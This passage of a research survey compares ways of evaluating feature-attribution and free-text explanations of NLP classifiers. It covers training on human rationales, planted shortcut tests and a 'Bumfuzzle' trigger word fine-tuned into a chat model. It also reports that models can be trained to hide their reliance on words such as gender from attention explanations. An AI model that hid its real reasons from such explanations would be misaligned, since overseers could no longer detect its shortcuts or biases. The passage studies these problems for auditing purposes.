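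In Rathee and colleagues' results, agreement for one network ranged from 0.37 with one explainer, integrated gradients, to 0.67 with another, GradCAM. GradCAM scored 0.67 on all four networks, so the score varied more with the explainer than with the network it was meant to evaluate. The researchers conclude that low plausibility can come from the network or the explainer and that these causes are impossible to separate. This is true when the agreement score is the only evidence, but separate evidence of faithfulness can narrow down the cause.

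### Usefulness to readers

Another defence of agreement is that explanations are for people. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility as a desirable property, partly because it helps people accept explanations.

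Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a goal, though they accept that people struggle with implausible explanations. In an earlier study, they showed neurosurgeons explanations of a model that graded brain tumours from scans. The doctors preferred heat maps that missed relevant regions to heat maps that included irrelevant ones, because the irrelevant regions confused them. Jin and colleagues blame the format, since a heat map shows which regions the model used but leaves the doctor to work out why they matter. They recommend adding that reason to the explanation instead of moving the highlight to where a doctor expects it. In NLI, for example, a highlight on "outdoors" would be easier to understand with a note that the word occurs mostly in entailed hypotheses.

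*The XAI alignment problem* also argues that making every explanation plausible damages trust. People normally take a sensible explanation as a sign of a sound decision. If the explanations for wrong answers look just as good, users who notice will trust the model too little, and users who don't will trust it too much. Users who trust it too much can't catch its mistakes, so a person working with the model does no better than the model alone. This is a position paper and reports no new experiments on this, but its argument applies to any method, faithful or not, that makes wrong answers look as well supported as right ones.

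Jin and colleagues still allow agreement as an intermediate measure. One proposal is to measure how closely agreement tracks the quality of the model's decisions, so that users can take an implausible explanation as a sign of a likely error. The imaginary system that marks punctuation whenever the model is wrong would score well on this, so Jin and colleagues also require explanations to be truthful.

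The two requirements conflict when a model is right for the wrong reason. If a model correctly answers "entailment" because of the word "outdoors", a truthful explanation may look implausible. If "quality" means correctness, the explanation loses points for looking implausible. Jin and colleagues also mention a measure by Adebayo and colleagues that checks whether low agreement signals a spurious correlation. The same explanation would count as a success on that measure.

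## What happens when explanations are trained to match human rationales?

A high agreement score is weak evidence of faithfulness even when nobody has trained for agreement. Researchers can also train for agreement directly by using human rationales as extra training data. The meaning of the score then depends on which part of the system the training changed.

Let θ stand for the weights of a classifier *f* and φ for the weights of a separate explainer *g*. Training only the explainer means choosing φ to minimize

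mismatch(g(x), H)

where H is the human rationale. θ doesn't appear in this loss, so the classifier keeps whatever shortcut it had. Training the classifier means choosing θ to minimize

error(f(x), label) + λ × mismatch(E(f, x), H)

where E is an attribution method applied to the classifier and λ sets the weight of the second term. Now θ affects both terms, so training can remove a shortcut. But it may not, because the second term depends on θ only through E. Any change that makes the attribution scores look more human lowers the loss, even if the classifier still uses the shortcut.

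### Training the explainer

An explainer trained on human rationales could learn to highlight "dogs", "field", "animals" and "outdoors" for any classifier, including the made-up one that answers "entailment" because of "animals" and "outdoors". If that classifier relied on "there" instead, the explainer would still highlight those four words and leave out the only one that mattered.

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, present a framework that can train an explainer this way or train it together with the classifier. The full loss covers three objectives, which are accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility:

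L = L_task + α_c × L_comp + α_s × L_suff + α_p × L_plaus

L_task rewards correct labels. The two faithfulness terms are L_comp, which rewards the classifier for doing badly without the highlighted words, and L_suff, which rewards it for doing well with only those words. L_plaus penalizes the explainer for each word on which it differs from the human rationale. Chan and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for each of the three α weights.

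In one version, the classifier and the explainer are separate language models. Picking the top-scoring words is a yes-or-no step, so the faithfulness terms can't adjust the explainer. The explainer learns only from human rationales, and the classifier adapts to its highlights. The full loss therefore combines both interventions.

The table compares integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier, a separate explainer trained only on rationales, and the two-model version with all three objectives. Agreement is again the area under the precision-recall curve.

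| Dataset | Agreement: integrated gradients | Agreement: rationales only | Agreement: all objectives | Compr.: integrated gradients | Compr.: rationales only | Compr.: all objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| Movies | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.134 | 0.024 | 0.283 |
| CoS-E | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.216 | 0.180 | 0.293 |
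| MultiRC | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| e-SNLI | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.335 |

On Movies, training on rationales alone raised agreement from 0.09 to 0.94, while comprehensiveness fell to almost zero. On e-SNLI, the same training nearly doubled agreement and hardly changed comprehensiveness, even though the explainer had learned nothing about the classifier. Comprehensiveness may have held steady because many of the words people mark in e-SNLI, including cue words, also matter to the classifier.

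The integrated gradients baseline is also weak because Chan and colleagues ran it with only three steps along its path to save computation. With 50 steps, its comprehensiveness on SST rose from 0.119 to 0.265, well above the 0.142 of the explainer trained on rationales.

Adding the faithfulness terms improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets compared with training on rationales alone. On e-SNLI, for example, sufficiency improved from 0.371 to 0.346. Accuracy or F1 on the task fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. But these classifiers were trained on the same kind of deletion that is used to compute the scores.

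In another experiment, Chan and colleagues fixed the highlights in advance and trained SST classifiers to depend on them. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 for the human rationales, 0.242 for the words people had *not* marked, and 0.171 for random highlights. A classifier can apparently learn to do well on deletion tests even when the highlights make no sense, so after this kind of training a good score is weaker evidence about how it handles intact text.

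Chan and colleagues combine faithfulness, agreement with human rationales, and accuracy into one score, weighted equally. Their best version beats earlier methods on this score by 32.9% on average. On Movies, however, the explainer trained only on rationales scores 0.667 overall, but only 0.024 out of 1 for faithfulness. A version trained for faithfulness but not for agreement with human rationales scores lower overall, at 0.601, but 0.744 for faithfulness.

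High agreement also takes very few human rationales. With rationales for only 0.5% of SST's training sentences (about 35), the versions with all objectives reached an agreement of about 0.75.

In a user study, five people tried to guess a model's answer from its highlighted words. For one competing system trained on rationales, they guessed correctly only 41% of the time, although its agreement with human rationales on SST was 0.86. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", the system's highlight resembled the human one, but its answer was "positive". An explainer that imitates human rationales doesn't show when the model is wrong. Participants were still more confident with this system's highlights than with those of the other trained systems.

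### Training the classifier

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the other approach for neural networks, after earlier work on simpler classifiers. A person marks the parts of the input that should be irrelevant, and the loss penalizes large gradients there:

error(f(x), label) + λ × Σ A_d × (gradient at d)²

A_d is 1 if the person marked part d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues say this works if explanations faithfully describe the model's behavior, because constraining the explanations should then change the behavior too.

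Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on normal digits. Because the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was, they could apply the penalty to the squares, and test accuracy returned to the normal level. This is good evidence that the training removed the shortcut, because the test changed the cue instead of relying on an explanation.

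In NLI, one could apply this penalty to every word that people left unmarked. That would work against a shortcut based on "there", but not against the made-up classifier. Both of its cue words are in the human rationale, so its penalty is already zero.

A loss that asks for equal weight on every marked word is stricter. With four marked words, the target is 0.25 each. The classifier's weights of 2 and 1.5 amount to shares of 0.57 and 0.43, with nothing for "dogs" and "field", so the squared mismatch is

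(0.57 − 0.25)² + (0.43 − 0.25)² + 2 × (0 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.26

This falls to zero once all four words have equal weight. The classifier then uses the premise, but it may still just add up evidence from the four words without comparing the sentences.

### Rationale training in NLI

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used a loss of this stricter kind in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021). They trained BERT on SNLI and penalized the squared difference between its last-layer attention weights and a target that divided attention equally among the words in the e-SNLI rationales. When workers had highlighted only hypothesis words, the researchers took the target words from the written explanations instead, so that the target could include the premise.

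After training on human rationales, the model's attention predicted which premise words people had highlighted with an F1 of 0.57, up from almost zero. The layer below, which was not supervised, also gave the premise more attention (55%, up from 31%). Accuracy changed much less, from 89.77% to 90.17% on the SNLI test set and from 79.36% to 80.15% on its Hard part. Training on shuffled rationales made the model slightly worse than the baseline, so the gain depended on which words people had chosen.

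The gain on Hard examples is twice as large in percentage points, but the model also made twice as many errors there before training. Training removed about 4% of the errors in both cases. If it had mainly stopped the model from relying on hypothesis cues, one would expect it to have removed a larger share of the errors on Hard examples. The figures are at least as consistent with a slight general improvement.

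### When only the explanation changes

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked whether this kind of training changes what a classifier relies on. They trained sentiment classifiers so that attributions from one method matched human rationales, then examined the classifiers with other attribution methods.

When Ferreira and colleagues trained a classifier's top-layer attention to match human rationales, attention's agreement score rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. The score for a method that traces information through the whole network barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, and the score for another method rose only from 59.0 to 64.5. They conclude that the classifier's strategy mostly stayed the same but was hidden in the lower layers, where the loss doesn't reach.

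These classifiers still did better on reviews from other sources. On one set of film reviews, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Better results on new data, including the gains that Stacey and colleagues report, therefore don't show that a classifier has started to rely on the words people mark.

Ferreira and colleagues did change the explanations from all of the attribution methods at once, by training on a method that combines attention across layers and forcing its mismatch with the rationales to be very low. The whole-network score rose from 58.5 to 76.9, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test set and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the film reviews. Agreement between several attribution methods is better evidence than agreement with the one used in training, though that evidence still comes from explanations.

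Models can also be trained deliberately to hide what they rely on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to give very little attention to certain words, such as those that reveal gender, and found that the models could still rely on these words with little loss of accuracy. People who saw the attention scores of a gender-biased model believed that it wasn't using gender. Low attention to a word that a model isn't supposed to use is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it, especially if the developer had a reason to make the model look fair.

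### Trading accuracy for plausibility

A loss without an attribution method gives the classifier no explanation to manipulate. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, use this one:

w₁ × classification error + w₂ × rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss is low if the classifier supports the correct label more strongly given only the human rationale than given random words from the same text. Resck and colleagues trained a series of classifiers with different weights, explained them with LIME, and picked a good compromise for each dataset. The table shows how the chosen classifiers differ from ones trained only for accuracy. Accuracy and agreement are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements in every column.

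| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Sufficiency | Compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| | Word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| | Word counts | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
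| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| | Word counts | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Agreement with human rationales improved in all nine cases, but usually by less than 1.5 points, and the largest gain came with a drop of more than nine points in accuracy. Resck and colleagues chose the trade-offs between agreement and accuracy by hand from test results, which may make the smaller gains look better than they are.

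The paper concludes that its method preserves faithfulness, mainly because sufficiency improved. But the classifiers had been trained on rationales without the surrounding text, which should make them better at labeling fragments regardless of how they use a full text. If they had come to depend more on the marked words, comprehensiveness should have risen too, but it fell in six of the nine cases.

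Resck and colleagues argue that pursuing plausibility is justified because they never adjust the explainer to convince anyone. This is an advantage over training the explainer, because LIME can produce more human-looking highlights only if the classifier's outputs change. But the method may not remove shortcuts. For the language models, they trained only the final layer, and they note that changing a network's shortcuts requires updating most or all of its weights. They also didn't test the method on NLI.

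### Should a model trained on rationales agree with them?

If training a model on human rationales changed what the model uses, low agreement with those rationales would count against the explanation. But in the attention experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, agreement more than doubled with little sign of such a change. Establishing that the training changed what the model uses therefore requires a test that doesn't rely on the explanation.

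Glockner and colleagues tested rationale training on their models that answer from a single sentence, using a task where the model checks a claim against a document. The share of sentences the models used that people had also marked rose from 80% to 92%. They then used a test set that pairs each claim with evidence for and against it, so that cues in the claim don't help. F1 rose from 65.1 to 67.8, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs, while both versions scored about 90 on the ordinary test. The models receive the claim along with every sentence, so they can select the right evidence and still answer from cues in the claim.

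A model's ability to recognize the words people mark also seems separate from its ability to benefit from them. Kamp and colleagues found no apparent relation between how well models identify the words in a rationale and how sufficient those words are for the label. They also found that guiding a model's attention with highly informative rationales was unlikely to help it classify the example correctly.

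A suitable check for NLI would be to swap the premise, as in the counterfactual attentiveness test. If a model trained on rationales changes its answers appropriately, an explanation that leaves out the premise is probably wrong. If the model keeps its answers, an explanation that highlights many premise words is suspect, however closely it matches the human rationale. Neither Stacey and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues ran this test, so it is still unclear how much rationale training reduces a model's reliance on cues in the hypothesis.

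## Which explanation methods find a shortcut that was planted?

Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty about what a model uses by planting the shortcut themselves. They add a cue to the training data, check that the trained model relies on it, and see whether an attribution method ranks the cue above the other words. Ross and colleagues did something similar when they put gray squares in the corners of digit images.

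When a shortcut has been planted, precision is measured against the planted words instead of the human rationale. People choose a rationale by reading the text, whereas an experiment on the model shows that it relies on the planted words. If the planted cue is the word "the", highlighting "the" counts as correct, although nobody would mark it as evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes planted cues as important because they provide a known answer about what the model relies on, which a human rationale alone can't.

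### Why deletion tests aren't enough

Deletion tests don't need human rationales either, but they tend to favor methods that work the same way, because a deletion test is itself an attribution method. Ju and colleagues call this the second logic trap. For example, when a highlight is a single word, its comprehensiveness equals the word's score under leave-one-out, the method that deletes one word at a time.

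They compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on a BERT sentiment classifier. Marg replaces a word with alternatives to which BERT assigns a high probability in that position. HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller phrases and scores each one by replacing everything else with a padding symbol. Higher values are better in every column.

| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
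|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Marg leads the replacement test by only 0.013, which could be due to chance, but HEDGE's move from last place to first is less likely to be due to chance.

Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare methods at all. This may be too strong, because each test measures the effect of one kind of change, and a method that did well under several kinds would deserve some trust.

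Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tried this on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that a method ranked highest (the highlight) and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the highlight preserved the model's prediction better than random highlights of the same length. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat the random highlights 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% of the time under replacement. Gradients scored 83.7% and 83.4%, so which method looks better depends on the test. For Qwen, attention scored about 77% in both tests, which is better evidence that its highlights matter to the model's prediction.

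Comparing the highlights with random ones showed that they did worse in 18 of 56 deletion tests, which a raw sufficiency score wouldn't reveal. Basu and Chakraborty also found no detectable correlation between these results and overlap with the human rationales in e-SNLI, although their sample was too small to rule out a weak one.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) proposes another improvement for language models, which is to rewrite the text so that it still reads naturally. But even with better edits, researchers still have no independent answer to check a method against.

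### How to plant a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example in which four common explanation methods disagree about the word "eastwood" in a film review classified by a BERT model. One method gave the word the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on people's names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

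Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the methods should find.
2. Add synthetic examples that contain the shortcut to a real dataset, and make a test set in which every example contains it.
3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same kind on the mixed data.
4. Check that the second model relies on the shortcut.
5. Have each attribution method rank the words of the test examples for that model.
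6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The researchers used three types of shortcut, here called A, B and C. All are made of invented tokens that don't occur in the original data.

- **Single token:** A means one label and B means the other.
- **Token in context:** A and B determine the label only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on whether A comes before B or after it.

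The last two imitate shortcuts in real data. BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the other words in the rating, and the order of the words matters.

To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copy a random text from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule alone, so an enthusiastic review can end up with a negative label. These examples make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone doesn't predict the label.

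To check that the model uses the cue, the researchers compared models trained on the mixed data with models trained on the original data. They used three datasets and two kinds of network, BERT and an LSTM (an older, recurrent design). On the synthetic test sets, the models trained on mixed data had at least 99.7% accuracy, while the others had 50%, no better than guessing. Since the labels have nothing to do with the rest of the text, only the planted tokens can explain the difference. Training on the mixed data barely changed accuracy on the original test sets.

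The checks are convincing for the single token but less complete for the other two types. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains C, so a model that relied only on A or B would also pass. For the ordered pair, a model could pass by relying only on whichever token comes first. The ordinary examples with stray tokens should make both strategies less likely, but testing on texts with one token missing would check for them more directly.

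The protocol has two metrics. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top k in the ranking, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a two-token shortcut first and the other hundredth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 100.

### The best method depends on the model

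Gradient methods have to turn a list of numbers into one score per word. If a word's representation is x₁, x₂, … and the gradient is g₁, g₂, …, two common choices are

gradient norm (L2) = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

gradient times input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

In the second formula, positive and negative terms can cancel, so an important word can get a score near zero. The norm avoids this, but because it is never negative, it can't show which label a word supports. Some researchers considered it unsuitable for that reason.

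The table shows the range of precision across the three datasets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews) and Toxicity (comments from Wikipedia). Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings, and the table uses one of the better ones for each network.

| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
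| | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm is clearly the best method, with a precision of at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Gradient times input never exceeds 0.59. On SST-2, where texts average only 20 tokens and one token decides the answer, it ranks that token first just 29% of the time.

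For the LSTM, gradient times input finds the single token every time, while the gradient norm misses it in most Toxicity comments. On the two-token shortcuts, the norm scores about 0.5, which is typical of a method that finds one token and misses the other. The checks don't rule out that the LSTM reacts mostly to one of the tokens, which would explain part of this low score. But integrated gradients and LIME often find both, so the second token probably has some influence.

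A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm lowers precision to between 0.38 and 0.45. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. The results of integrated gradients depend on the baseline input. For BERT on IMDB, the method's precision on the single-token shortcut is 0.99 with the mask symbol as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding symbol. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report that a developer "checked the model with integrated gradients" unless it includes the settings.

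Precision can also make a method look more useful than it is. For BERT on IMDB, LIME has a precision of 0.77 on the token-in-context shortcut but a mean rank of 97. It usually ranks one of the shortcut's two tokens near the top but often ranks the other among ordinary words, so a reader would be unlikely to work out the rule. The gradient norm has a mean rank of 2, the best possible.

These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. The experiment also doesn't show how the methods rank the same tokens when a model ignores them. The tokens are new to BERT's vocabulary, so a method might rank them highly partly because they are unusual.

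### Cues that the model has to use

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. In an earlier experiment, other researchers gave pictures of dogs and birds different backgrounds and counted only the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset and found that it could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been true.

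They solve this by weakening every other clue. For a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that doesn't use the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

They add the cue according to the new labels, so a model that scores well above this limit must use the cue. If r is 0.5, nothing in the original text predicts the label.

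One experiment used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the text. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% of the attention on average.

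In a harder version, the label determined the articles in only one half of each review. The articles in the other half were also all "a" or all "the", but chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, attention gave the uninformative ones about as much weight. As with the recurrent network that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the numbers at each position also carry information from nearby words. The attention weights may therefore correctly describe a step inside the network without showing which words it used.

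Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select some words and classify the text using only those words. When all the articles were informative, the selections were nearly perfect in most cases. In the harder version, the models still selected almost only articles, but some of those articles were uninformative, especially when the models were trained by reinforcement learning. As with Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence models, a reader can't tell which of the selected words the classifier ignores.

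The same researchers planted blurring, watermarks and other changes in photographs of birds. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. On average, it put 69% of the attribution inside an altered region that covered 40% of the image, although nearly all of it should have been there.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can answer "negative" because the watermark's usual place is empty, so a correct explanation has to point to that empty place. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct explanation to include every place where a cue could appear.

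Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar result for text in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied features that a separate network had extracted from inside GPT-2 Small. They inserted or deleted sentiment words and checked whether attribution scores identified the affected features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

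### Tracing a planted name through GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) considered earlier planted cues extreme and used actors' names instead. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify them. In a small share of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two planted names, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

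The researchers measured how much the model relied on the names by swapping them in test reviews and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. With the planted names in 0.3% of training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% with the original actor to 33.4% with the "positive" actor, and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% with the "negative" one. At 1%, the model got nearly all of these mismatched reviews wrong, where the name pointed to the opposite label. In another test, accuracy on mismatched reviews fell by 4 points even though the names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched the label in only 80% of those.

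The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut. They ran GPT-2 on a review with a planted name and again with a random name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second. If this greatly changed the model's preference between the labels, the component helped carry the shortcut. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last two layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between word positions, and these moved a preference for one label from the name to the position where the model gives its answer.

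This led to a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads that most favor one label over the other and computes

score(word) = Σ over heads (attention to the word × label preference carried from the word)

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name. A good method should score the planted actor higher than the random name, rather than highlight any name. HTA and LIME distinguished the two about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold in advance. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

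HTA had an advantage in this test because the researchers designed HTA after finding out how GPT-2 handles this shortcut. They also warn that when a model does read the whole sentence, it may store its conclusion at the final full stop, which HTA would then highlight.

Switching off the heads that HTA selected gave stronger evidence that they matter. It reduced the average accuracy loss on mismatched reviews from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than a point.

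### A trigger word in a chat model

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in a more recent model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one version mildly and another aggressively, and both gave the planted reply in 100% of tests. The aggressive training cut the model's score on a set of maths problems from about 50% to 8%.

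The table shows roughly what share of the attribution went to the trigger word. Feature ablation blanks out one word at a time. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

| Method | Mild training | Aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

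Feature ablation's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because removing one word at a time is almost certain to find the shortcut when a reply depends on one word. The planted shortcut suits the method, which is another instance of the second logic trap.

The mildly trained model's results are more surprising. It responded to the trigger just as reliably, yet every method gave the trigger less than a tenth of the attribution. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps this version also needed other parts of the prompt, in which case some of the attribution they received was correct. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a model reacts to the trigger.

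### Would these methods find a natural shortcut?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted cues are simpler and stronger than natural ones. An invented token can determine the label every time, whereas "outdoors" only makes entailment more likely, competes with other cues and may be part of the real evidence. None of the tests used NLI, either.

The experiments partly support the objection. LIME found the single-token shortcut in BERT almost every time but did worse on both two-token shortcuts. In the bird photographs, no method reliably found the less visible changes, which people most need help noticing. Eshuijs and colleagues found that when the planted names were rarer, more parts of the model were involved and the most important head reacted similarly to planted and random names. However, the model also relied less on the rarest names, so there was less for a method to find.

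Another complication with natural cues is that models trained on the same data can use different ones. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained on MNLI use such cues. One language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove a cue while keeping the correct label, and another checked the result. If the classifier then became less confident in the label associated with the cue, *UNMASK* concluded that it had relied on the cue. This test confirmed 9 of 10 cues for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, which didn't use the contradiction cues that BERT did.

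Such edits offer a partial standard for testing attribution methods on natural shortcuts. If removing a word usually lowers BERT's confidence, a method that always scores the word near zero is missing its influence. But the edits don't show how high the word should rank in a particular pair, because the model uses other words too. Another confirmed cue, the overlap between the two sentences, can't be attributed to any single word. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to specific tokens partly because readers would struggle to recognize a more abstract rule from a few highlighted words.

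A method's failure to find a planted cue is more informative than its success. If it can't find the one token that decides the answer, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue in the same kind of model. Success shows only that the method can find that type of cue, at that strength, in that kind of model.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their explanation methods on models that are certain to use a known cue. Because results vary so much, the dry run should use the same kind of network and settings as the real audit. For NLI, the planted cue could be an ordinary word in the hypothesis that predicts the label about as well as "outdoors" does. Developers should also train a second model on data where the word doesn't predict the label, because a method that still highlights it is reacting to the word itself.

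## Do language models mention their shortcuts when they explain themselves?

An attribution method can only score words in the input, but a language model can write out its reasons. Its explanation could state a shortcut outright, for example "I answered entailment because the hypothesis contains *outdoors*". If models wrote such sentences, auditors would find them much easier to read than a heat map.

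### Writing reasons from the hypothesis alone

An early experiment suggested that asking for reasons would expose shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write e-SNLI explanations and another of the same kind to predict labels, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network was right 66 times. The explanations scored 6.83 points out of 100, even with partial credit for giving some of the required reasons. The researchers concluded that, for this kind of network, correct explanations are about ten times harder to produce from spurious correlations than correct labels. If so, asking a model to explain its labels would expose the shortcut if it had learned only that "outdoors" goes with entailment.

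But the explanation network failed because it lacked information. A correct explanation for the pair about the dogs has to mention the dogs and the field, and a network that never receives the premise has no information about either. A full-input model receives both sentences, so it could base its label on "outdoors" alone and still write "dogs are animals and a field is outdoors". That explanation correctly justifies the label but doesn't give the model's actual reason for choosing it.

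Training on human explanations makes a model less likely to mention its shortcuts. A model that imitates e-SNLI's written explanations learns to cite the evidence people use, even if its own predictions rely on something else. The same is true of an explainer trained on human highlights.

Camburu and colleagues also trained models on the full input, including one that predicted a label and then explained it. Its accuracy was about 84%, the same as without explanations, but only 34.68% of its explanations were correct on the pairs it had labeled correctly. They then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone. In the best version, 64.27% of explanations were correct, and accuracy fell by about two points. They considered this better grounds for trusting that correct labels came from the right reasons.

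Reversing the order, so that one network writes the explanation and a second predicts the label from it, guarantees that the label depends on the explanation. But as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, the first network has to predict a label implicitly in order to write the explanation. It could do this from a cue in the hypothesis and then phrase the explanation to fit. The phrasing alone gives the second network ample information about the label, since a classifier that read only the human explanations in e-SNLI recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

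Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model trained to produce labels and explanations together could learn to produce both well without using the same information for each. They tested the language model T5 by checking whether noise in the input damaged labels and explanations to a similar degree, and whether gradients identified the same input words as important for both. T5 did well on both tests. They describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and a model that relies on a shortcut could also have them. For example, the word "outdoors" might affect the label because the model uses it as a cue, and affect the explanation because it gives the model something to write about.

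### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can plant a shortcut to test written reasons, as they do to test attribution methods. Most of these experiments examine a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
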